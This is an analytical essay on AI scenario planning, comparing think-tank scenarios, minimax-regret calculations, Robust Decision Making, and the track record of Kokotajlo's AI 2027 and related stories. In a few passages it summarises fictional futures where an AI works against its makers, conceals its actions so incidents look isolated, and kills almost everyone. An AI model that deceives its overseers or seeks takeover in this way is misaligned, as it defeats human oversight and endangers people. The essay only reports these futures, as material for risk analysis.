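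The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same kind of analysis as the UK office but reached quite different scenarios. It collected 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them that way. This gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team dropped those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it revised with advice from 20 experts.

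*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. The two endings of a scenario can differ greatly. In the Plateau, one last huge training run either disappoints, which gives society time to adapt to cheap and useful AI, or succeeds, after which hackers get hold of a powerful open model.

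Unlike the British scenarios, these include a lot of government action. In one ending of Diplomacy, a global licensing system makes AI safe but lets a few licensed firms corner the market. An ending like this helps a reader see where a decision could lead, but it makes the scenario hard to use for testing a licensing policy, because the writers have already decided how licensing turns out.

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but chose not to, because it wanted readers to take each future seriously and look at the decisions leading to it. Yet one of the main conclusions of *The future of AI*, its overview of the scenarios, is that futures without disruption are unlikely.

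All three groups took both slow and very fast progress seriously, but they did not reach this view independently. Hobbs and Docherty advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Hobbs also contributed to the UK scenarios as an outside expert. The centre also took the British use of morphological analysis as support for its own. Similar futures in all three sets therefore give a department less confirmation than they would if the groups had worked separately.

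### Putting a number on regret

A stress test often shows that a plan does well in some futures and badly in others, and the department still has to decide. It can compare options without probabilities by calculating regret. An option's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option in that future.

In an invented example, a benefits agency has to decide who may stop a payment that looks fraudulent. It could let an AI system decide alone, have the system make recommendations to an official who makes the final decision, or have officials do all the work without AI. The agency estimates the total cost of each option, including staff, missed fraud and compensation for people whose payments it wrongly stopped. The table gives the costs in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

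| | Slow progress | Capable and secure AI | Capable but insecure AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full automation** | 2 (0) | 1 (0) | 20 (12) | 12 |
| **Human final decision** | 5 (3) | 6 (5) | 8 (0) | 5 |
| **No automation** | 8 (6) | 12 (11) | 10 (2) | 11 |

Full automation is the cheapest option in two of the three futures. But if AI is capable and insecure, outsiders manipulate the system into stopping thousands of legitimate payments, and the agency pays £20 million when it could have paid £8 million, a regret of £12 million. Doing without AI avoids this loss but costs £11 million more than necessary if AI is capable and secure. Leaving the final decision to a human is the robust choice because it does acceptably in every future, never costing more than £5 million above the cheapest option.

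The rule behind this choice, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same rule to climate policy. The study built 100 models of the climate and economy from published work, used them to produce candidate policies, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. In this analysis, planning for the chance that the model is wrong led to faster cuts in emissions.

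### Does the worst case count for too much?

Critics object that minimax regret gives the worst case too much weight. The £12 million counts in full whether the chance of insecure AI is 50% or 0.1%. An agency that always chose this way would spend a lot of money protecting itself against unlikely events.

Probabilities show how much is at stake. Let *p* be the chance of capable but insecure AI, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely. The expected costs in millions of pounds are then

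Full automation: (1 − *p*) × 1.5 + 20*p* = 1.5 + 18.5*p*

Human final decision: (1 − *p*) × 5.5 + 8*p* = 5.5 + 2.5*p*

Full automation is cheaper only when 16*p* is less than 4, which means *p* is below 25%. At 5%, the agency would expect to pay about £2.4 million for full automation and £5.6 million for human decisions. If it had good reason to believe the 5% figure, keeping officials in charge would be expensive insurance, at least on cost alone.

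The usual reply is that people turn to regret because they have no such number. That is fair, but the calculation only requires the agency to judge whether *p* is above or below 25%. Experts who estimate 5% and 15% don't need to settle their disagreement, because they would choose the same option. If one estimates 10% and another 40%, regret won't settle their dispute, but they know they need to work out which side of 25% *p* is on.

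Defenders also point out that minimax regret is less gloomy than simply choosing the option with the best worst outcome. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that simpler rule often too conservative. In the agency's table, it would rank no automation, with a worst cost of £12 million, far above full automation with £20 million. Minimax regret puts them almost level, at 11 and 12, because refusing to use AI wastes so much money when AI works well. (Both rules pick the human final decision here.)

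A harder problem is that the result depends on the cost of a disaster, which is often the figure people know least about. If full automation under insecure AI cost less than £13 million instead of £20 million, its largest regret would fall below £5 million and the agency should automate. The agency should check its £20 million estimate before relying on the table.

### Who chooses the futures?

Another objection is that whoever chooses the futures determines the answer. If the agency leaves out insecure AI, full automation has no regret in the remaining futures and is clearly the best option. The agency could instead keep all three futures and add a fourth, in which AI is insecure and overworked officials approve whatever it recommends. In that future, full automation might cost £20 million, no automation £10 million, and the human final decision £22 million, because the agency pays for both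 the mistakes and the officials. The largest regrets would then be £12 million for full automation, £12 million for the human final decision and £11 million for no automation, so the agency should do without AI, even though the first three futures are unchanged.

Adding an option that nobody wants can change which option has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose option A costs 10 in one future and 4 in another, while B costs 6 and 9. A's maximum regret is 4 and B's is 5, so A is the better choice by this rule. If option C is added, costing 0 and 30, A's maximum regret rises to 10 and B's to 6. B is now the best choice, and C is the worst, with a maximum regret of 26.

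The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because it wanted to limit the number of scenarios and thought misuse was more relevant to policy. It did not find the omitted futures unlikely. Anyone who tests a policy on open models against its scenarios will see the harm more often than the benefits.

Forecasts have the same problem, because a forecaster also has to decide what to consider, but pointing this out doesn't help the agency. It would do better to publish the list of futures before anyone calculates the results, and let people who dislike the plan add some of their own. A more ambitious solution is to have a computer generate thousands of futures, so that nobody has to pick a handful in advance.

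Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, does this. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with ordinary analysis, which describes a best estimate of the future. Robust Decision Making starts from the plan and searches for futures in which it fails. For the benefits agency it could work like this, again with invented numbers:

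1. Officials, technical staff and people who speak for claimants agree on the options, the unknowns and what counts as failure. The unknowns might include how often the AI makes mistakes, how easily outsiders can manipulate it and how long the agency takes to notice. An analyst builds a model that turns these into costs. The group calls any cost above £10 million a failure.
2. A computer runs every option through 5,000 combinations of the unknowns. Full automation fails in 600 of them.
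3. The analyst looks for simple conditions that most of the failures share and few of the successes do. In 540 of the 600, outsiders can manipulate the system and the agency needs more than a month to notice. These two conditions together make a scenario.
4. The group compares the options again with this scenario in mind, and asks how likely it would have to be before they preferred a different option. This is the 25% question from before.
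5. Somebody suggests an improvement, such as a limit on how many payments the system can stop in a day. The computer runs the new option through the same futures, and the group repeats the process until it finds a plan it can accept.

The computer spreads its runs over the whole range of each unknown, including values that nobody considers likely. The 600 failures therefore show which conditions make full automation fail, but the 12% failure rate across the runs is not the probability that it will fail.

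The UK office writes scenarios first, and departments then bring their plans to them. In Robust Decision Making, the scenario is derived from the plan's weaknesses, so it is relevant to the decision from the start, but another agency with a different plan would need a new one. Wack did something similar without a computer when he listed the "three miracles" needed for Shell's expansion to pay off. Lempert (2019) shares Wack's suspicion of forecasts, warning in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world.

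Generating futures by computer weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the computer varies only what somebody put into the model. If nobody thought of officials who approve everything, 5,000 runs will miss that possibility just as three scenarios did. The method also needs a model that people trust. Engineers have decent ones for reservoirs and flood defences, but nobody has one for how a society will respond to AI that can do most office work. For a question that broad, a few written scenarios are probably the better tool. An agency with good records of its own payments and mistakes could reasonably try the full method.

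### Signposts

A five-year plan can be adaptive, which means that it starts with one option and states in advance what would make the organisation switch to another. An adaptive plan relies on signposts, which are observable events that should lead the organisation to review or change the plan. The Government Office for Science asks departments to look for signposts by considering how they would know that they were moving towards one of the futures and what they would have to measure.

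The benefits agency might begin by leaving final decisions to officials and choose two signposts. If officials overturn fewer than one in 500 of the AI's recommendations for a whole year, the agency will consider letting it decide simple cases alone. If outsiders manipulate the system even once, officials will work without it until engineers have fixed the fault. The agency should write these numbers down beforehand, because by the time they matter, somebody will have a reason to disregard them.

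The first of these signposts is ambiguous. Officials may overturn few recommendations because the AI is nearly always right, or because they have stopped checking. In Transformation Economy people override AI less and less, and in Take-Off they approve recommendations they struggle to understand. To find out whether officials are still checking, the agency could add recommendations with known errors to the queue and count how many the officials catch.

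Some futures may give no clear warning. In Take-Off, the system conceals what it is doing, so incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work. An agency that waited for proof would not act before the damage was done.

A signpost is also useless if it comes too late to act on. Suppose the agency automates fully in 2028, dismisses its caseworkers and discovers in 2030 that the system is insecure. It cannot hire and train replacements in a few weeks. It could instead keep a small reserve of trained staff, at a cost of £1 million in every future. If the reserve took over early enough to cut the total cost under insecure AI from £20 million to £12 million, full automation with a reserve would cost £3 million, £2 million and £12 million in the original three futures. Its largest regret would be £4 million, which is lower than if officials kept the final decision. But if the warning came late and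 the total was £14 million, the largest regret would be £6 million, and the agency would do better to leave the final decision with its officials.

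## The view that one detailed story serves best

A team that writes five futures has limited time for each. Some writers would rather put all their effort into one future and describe it month by month, with dates and numbers. The best known of them is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about AI from 2022 to 2026. That period is almost over, so readers can now compare the story with what happened.

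### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo wrote about 2022 first. He then took that year as given, asked what would follow in 2023, and continued this way through 2026. He thought most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is not how real events come about.

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method with shorter periods. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

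"AI 2027" describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, where AI takes over programming in early 2027. China steals the company's model. The AI speeds up AI research, and within about a year it is far better than people at every mental task. A committee sees signs that the AI is working against its makers and has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The authors thought this ending more likely, but they also wrote one in which the company slows down and people survive.

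The main argument for so much detail is that it exposes gaps that general statements hide. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says the team tried to write a better ending that would still go well if making AI safe took longer than a pause of two or three months. They couldn't come up with believable politics that would allow it. Someone who only calls for a long pause may never run into this problem.

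Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, wrote out a whole policy in this way. In their story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and each inspects the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write both stories, explains one result. The team estimated that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% could use them to develop a dangerous military AI, but would need more than ten years to do it. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. A proposal that said only "sign a treaty" would not have revealed this deadline. The AI Futures Project calls the exercise "scenario scrutiny" and thinks most AI policy proposals would fail it.

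Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written, though experiments show that readers often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. The AI 2027 team had to choose a goal for its rogue AI, and Lifland recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

Choosing the likeliest event at every step doesn't solve this. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any single month, the safe guess is that nothing does. But over three years, the chance of at least one such event is

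1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

so a writer who makes the safe guess 36 times produces a story that is probably too calm. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should have included more strange events, although critics would have picked on each of them.

Supporters also hope that a precise story will lead readers to say exactly where they disagree. The AI 2027 team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the submissions. Many readers focused on the year in the title.

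The format has attracted readers, including Vice President JD Vance, who read AI 2027 according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project announced that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Lifland thinks people finish a story when they would have stopped reading an abstract argument, and that a story makes the danger feel more real. That helps if the danger is real, but a good storyteller could also make an imaginary danger feel real.

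### Four purposes

Other writers have used the format for different purposes. In *Europe 2031*, Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues (2026) tell the story of Europe's decline through two fictional characters. They say they want to prompt Europe to act, not to predict its future. At least two of the four stories are not forecasts, and readers who treat them as forecasts will misjudge them.

| Story | Period | Declared purpose | What would count against it |
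|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) | 2022–2026 | The most realistic history its author could write | Events take a different course |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | 2025 to about 2030 | Predictive accuracy | Events take a different course or speed |
| *Europe 2031* (June 2026) | 2025–2031 | To make Europe act | Europe acts on it and regrets it |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) | 2026–2040 | To recommend a policy | The policy would fail, or a better one exists |

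*AI 2040* is also partly a conditional forecast. It predicts what would happen if governments adopted its plan, though it doesn't expect them to, and they probably never will.

According to Alexander, the authors assumed that America would choose wisely but required every other country to behave believably. The story can therefore help test whether the agreement would hold, but not whether an American president would sign it. One reader replied to the launch post that politicians were unlikely to adopt the authors' view of AI by 2028, and asked why no future in the text had the US government simply taking over the AI companies.

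### How the 2021 story turned out

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the 2021 story for 2022 to 2024. It counts 19 as right, 9 as partly right or unclear and 7 as wrong. The published totals for the last two groups are each one too low because of an addition error. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 right out of 9 for 2022 to 5 out of 10 for 2023 and 7 out of 16 for 2024.

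These are rough grades. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027.

The table adds some predictions for 2025 and 2026.

| In the story | Result |
|---|---|
| AI companies earn back training costs in about a year (2023) | Hit |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations (2024) | Close |
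| The US and China fight over chips with export controls (2024) | Hit, but the controls began in 2022 |
| Excitement about chatbots fades (2024) | Miss |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Miss |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | Happened in 2022 |
| Developers let models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger (2025) | Hit |
| AI assistants do serious paid work, and investors get very excited (2026) | Hit |
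| The internet splits into political territories, each with its own AI and propaganda (2026) | Mostly a miss |

The prediction about letting models run longer is probably the most impressive. In 2021, companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger, and models that reason at length before answering became central to AI progress only around the end of 2024.

Kokotajlo predicted technology better than society. He expected AI propaganda to reshape politics by 2024, and he mentioned in passing that Kamala Harris would win that year's presidential election. In his scenario for 2026, conservative Christians have their own buggy email, social network and payment system. He later conceded that nothing like this had happened, though he cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as a partial match.

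He also underestimated AI. The assistants in his 2026 run errands and keep people company in video games, and they learned their skills largely by playing games. In reality, programming mattered far more. By June 2026, according to *Europe 2031*, AI was writing most of the software at the leading AI companies and beginning to run its own research.

Kokotajlo had expected his story to diverge from events quickly. He asked anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that was more accurate. This is fair, because a list of correct predictions means little without a comparison. But people still read his story largely because it turned out well. If ten people had written such stories in 2021, the best one would look impressive today even if all ten had been guessing. A second success would therefore be better evidence of skill.

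The detail did not make the story's message obvious, either. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that AI took over the world in his unpublished draft for 2027. He thought many readers who expected human-level AI to be more than 20 years away had found his account of 2026 believable without noticing what it implied for 2027.

### AI 2027 so far

The AI Futures Project grades its own story, *AI 2027*, by how fast events are unfolding compared with the story's timeline. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they are taking twice as long. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65%.

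The results for 2025 were mixed. In the story, the best AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the story's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the story. The story's leading company, OpenBrain, was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real leader was at most two months ahead. The story was right that AI agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents took off.

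*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports several clear hits and misses in its authors' scenario for 2026. It rates the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. In the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into getting chips. As far as the scenario's authors can tell, this has not happened. The scenario was about right that Chinese models would be some six months behind, since one index put the gap at about four. Its largest error was in how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey its authors had chosen to measure this.

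The story also implied that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people about three working weeks. That looks wrong, because task length would have had to double about every six weeks from the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May, twice as fast as it has recently.

The authors use the pace to correct their forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything, during 2027. That is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, the same events would take

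21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

which moves them to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then added a year or less, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The 65% is less solid than it looks because it depends on averaging by category, such as revenue and computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The higher estimate in August doesn't prove that AI progress sped up, because it also left out some older predictions, including the 2025 test scores that the real models had missed.

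Dividing by the pace also assumes that the story has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. The people grading the story do check whether events are heading in a different direction altogether. But they also wrote it, so they can easily see a slow version of their plot where somebody else would see a different plot.

### The year in the title

In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to prevent misunderstandings. The note explained that 2027 had been the modal forecast for human-level AI, meaning the single most likely year, and that the median forecasts, the dates by which the chance was thought to be 50%, were somewhat later.

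The mode and median of a forecast can be far apart when something might happen soon but could also take decades. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year and still thinks there is an 84% chance that AI won't arrive then.

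Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admitted that the team kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as a future in which AI advances faster than in about 80% of the possibilities. Lifland likewise says that moving the date would have meant a lot of rewriting. This is a weakness of the format, because a forecaster can quickly update a number, but revising a long story also means moving every event that depends on it.

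Kokotajlo's median later moved to the end of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with later medians, and that some of them implied the team had been confident about 2027. The complaint is fair, but a team that calls its work a "best guess" and puts a year in the title should expect such coverage. The team itself says it did not report its old medians very prominently.

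### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* used a published mathematical model to support its date. The main criticism of the model came in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who went through the code, which was only about 300 lines long.

Much of the critique concerns the assumption that progress would be faster than exponential. The AI 2027 model gave considerable weight to a future in which each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes less time than the one before. As an illustration, suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

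6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

so after five years AI can complete tasks of any length at all. A forecaster who assumes this shape has assumed that AI will arrive soon, almost whatever the data show. The critic found the arguments for it weak. He also showed that a graph the team had shared did not match what its model typically produced.

Lifland and his co-authors accepted some of the criticism. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth and changed the model. Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. The critic thought most of his objections also applied to a version they had released earlier in June. Lifland still rejects the view that forecasts like this have little value.

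The error in the graph affected how accurate the forecast appeared. When the AI Futures Project later compared real progress on long coding tasks with the graph, progress was at 66% of the predicted speed. Compared with the path the model actually implied, it was at 104%.

We learn little about the story from correcting the model, because the story didn't come from it. Lifland says the date began as Kokotajlo's judgement, and that the timeline model came later, mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Readers could easily have thought the model produced the date. Still, the critic could find the errors only because the team had published its code and numbers. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, also ran the code and set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero. Nobody could check or adjust a prediction that AI will "transform everything soon"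 in this way.

### The cost of acting on a story

Europe 2031, published on 11 June 2026, describes only one future. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote it, had earlier helped to write the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios.

In *Europe 2031*, Europe relies too long on home-grown AI that is well behind the best. In 2027, criminals use a powerful open model to attack European organisations, and those that switched to European AI suffer most. In 2029, the United States rations access to its best AI, and most of Europe loses half the computing power it gets from American cloud companies. By 2031, Washington is about to seize ASML, the Dutch company whose chip-making machines the whole AI industry needs. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or wither in isolation.

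The paper recommends huge investments in data centres, chips and energy, in partnership with American companies. It also recommends an alliance of middle-sized powers, looser labour laws combined with support for people who lose their jobs, and a focus on robotics.

The story got attention in Brussels, and critics there and elsewhere soon objected that it describes the harm from doing nothing in detail but omits what could happen if Europe acted on the story's assumptions and they turned out to be false. Europe could spend a huge amount of money, miss its climate targets and become more dependent on American companies.

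The sums are large. The authors want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031. On their assumption that global demand will grow about tenfold, critics put this at 55 gigawatts (GW), compared with about 2 GW in Europe today. The figure is consistent with the story's own claim that Europe now has 5% of the world's total. If 2 GW is 5%, the world has about 40 GW. Ten times that is 400 GW, and 15% of it is 60 GW. Europe would have to almost double its capacity every year for five years. Running all the time, 55 GW would use

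55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 terawatt-hours

of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024.

If global demand grew threefold instead, the world would need only about 120 GW. Europe would then own nearly half of it, in specialised chips that lose value quickly. To calculate regret, a planner would need the cost of building and of not building in both futures. Europe 2031 covers one of those four cases, in which demand soars and Europe has not built.

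Critics also see a contradiction in the story's remedy. The characters suffer because Washington can cut off their AI, yet the remedy is to invite American companies to build more of Europe's data centres. When the story came out, Juijn said in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) that European ownership would be ideal but is no longer realistic, and that building a European cloud industry will take time. The proposed contracts would keep the data centres under European law and guarantee access to the best AI. The European Commission doubts that American companies' current offers of this kind protect Europe from foreign laws or from losing the service. A guarantee would also be worth least in the situation the story warns about, where computing power is scarce and Washington is willing to break promises.

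The authors say they chose a narrow focus because Europe cannot pursue any other goal for AI once it has lost its influence. This explains why they left out other problems with AI, but not the consequences of being wrong about this one. Defenders compare the story to a fire alarm, which nobody expects to come with a safety report. But a false fire alarm wastes only ten minutes, while the authors are asking for public and private investment on a scale that Europe has never attempted in peacetime.

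### A scenario that moved share prices

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has become so good that companies replace their office workers with it. Those people spend less, so companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI, which puts more people out of work. Unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by 38%.

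Citrini labelled the text a scenario and not a prediction, as bianet's *Citrini'nin 2028 senaryosu* reported. Share prices still fell when American markets opened on Monday. *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*, a report from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber, lists falls of more than 9% at the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler. The most telling example is DoorDash, which fell by 6.6%, because Citrini had named the delivery company as a business that AI assistants would undercut.

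The Dow Jones lost about 800 points, according to the Israeli news report Kikar HaShabbat's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה* (2026). A White House economist dismissed the text as science fiction. The economist Claudia Sahm objected that the government would step in long before things got that bad. The market's reaction surprised Alap Shah, who co-wrote the text, and he repeated that the text was a scenario.

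Citrini's text was not the only cause of the fall. TRT Haber also mentions uncertainty about American trade policy. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that investors had put so much money into AI, at such high prices, that any credible bad news could have made them sell. The reports show that the text spread widely and that the companies it described as threatened lost value the next day, but not how much of the fall it caused.

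Some investors probably read the scenario as a forecast, but an investor could have reason to sell without making that mistake. Someone who had never considered such a crisis, and now gave it a 5% chance, would have reason to pay about 2% less for shares in general, since 5% of the scenario's 38% fall is 1.9%. For a company like DoorDash the reduction could be larger. Investors had to estimate the probability themselves, because Citrini had described what might happen without saying how likely it was.

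## The view that scenarios need probabilities

Forecasters think that whenever somebody publishes scenarios without probabilities, readers guess the odds themselves, as the investors who sold DoorDash shares did. An official who reads five stories about 2030 and prepares equally for all of them is treating each as roughly 20% likely, while one who prepares only for the most memorable story is treating it as nearly certain. "Every policy is a prediction," wrote Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock in *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). On this view, a scenario's author who leaves out the odds leaves the guessing to readers who have thought about it less. Forecasters also argue that people guess badly and repeat some of the same mistakes.

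### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily finish the story thinking that it will probably come true.

The steps of a good scenario are rarely independent, because each event helps to cause the next. If the first step is 80% likely, and each later one is 95% likely once the step before it has happened, the whole story has a chance of

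0.8 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.50

so a critic who multiplies the steps as if they were unrelated can be badly wrong too. But however tightly the writer links the events, the story can't be more likely than its least likely step, and an eleventh step can't make it more likely.

This follows from the conjunction rule, by which A and B together are never more likely than B alone. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman documented in 1983. In one of their experiments, 93 people ranked how likely various outcomes were if Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, reached the 1981 final. 72% thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. The first outcome can't be more likely, because it includes losing the first set.

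Another experiment is closer to scenario planning. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. These are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating. The pattern was the same for oil, with estimates of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices.

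Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. Those asked only about diplomatic relations may not have been able to think of a way for them to collapse, and the other version supplied one, an invasion. That is an argument for scenarios, and Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability. A reader who has just finished one vivid scenario is in the same position as the forecasters whose question included the invasion.

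Stories also make careful plans look safer than they are. The ten-step plan above fails 89% of the time if the steps are independent. But each step will probably go well, and the plan can fail at any of the ten, so no single story covers its failure the way one story covers its success.

Estimating numbers for the parts of a scenario seems to help people avoid judging the whole more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of the students. When others first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% when the questions also asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. A scenario team could easily copy this by asking its readers to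 imagine 100 versions of 2031 and count those in which each step happens.

### Canada at 158%

Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, the experts typically rated the probability of three possible outcomes, and did barely better than someone who gave each a one-third chance. Tetlock called experts who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combine many small ideas foxes. The foxes were more accurate and more willing to change their minds.

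He also tried scenario exercises on his experts, asking them to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan described the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate. The foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and did better.

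The total grows because people consider each story by itself. In an invented example, someone who gives "Canada breaks up" 20% may, when asked separately, give 15% to Quebec leaving alone, 15% to the Atlantic provinces then joining Ontario, and 10% to Alberta turning to the United States, for a total of 40%. Each figure seems modest, and people don't go back to lower the chance they gave to Canada staying together.

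A planner can make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each by 1.58, which turns 40% into about 25%. This leaves their proportions unchanged, and the probabilities of vivid outcomes were probably inflated more than those of dull ones.

The impossible totals are stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy depends on how events turned out in one country, Canada, where Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. Had they chosen independence, some of the experts who took a break-up seriously would have seemed right.

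### Forty-five minutes of training

Better evidence comes from the forecasting tournament in which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues tested training methods. At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. They also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw how others' forecasts were distributed, or worked in teams, which made nine groups with an average of 177 people each.

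Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as happened in the Canadian exercise. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened before, average estimates from different sources and watch for overconfidence.

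The table shows the average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first week of a question, where lower is better.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| **Alone, seeing others' forecasts** | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| **In teams** | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. If the two kinds of training worked equally well, a difference this large between them would arise by chance about one time in forty. The benefit of scenario training was uneven, and in the last week of a question, teams with it scored slightly worse than teams with no training (0.24 against 0.22, where lower is better). The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

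Together with the Canadian exercise, this suggests that imagining more futures helps people who also make their probabilities add up, and can hurt people who don't. The test is weaker evidence about scenarios for 2031, because the questions were short-term and the volunteers had to make forecasts, which is what the training was for, rather than choose a policy.

### Tying a scenario to questions

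Few people could say afterwards whether a scenario had come true, which is a problem for the obvious approach of printing a probability next to each one. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem when it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its panel of experts. It asked them what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each description as the best match for reality. The average expected share for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger repeated it as a 23% chance.

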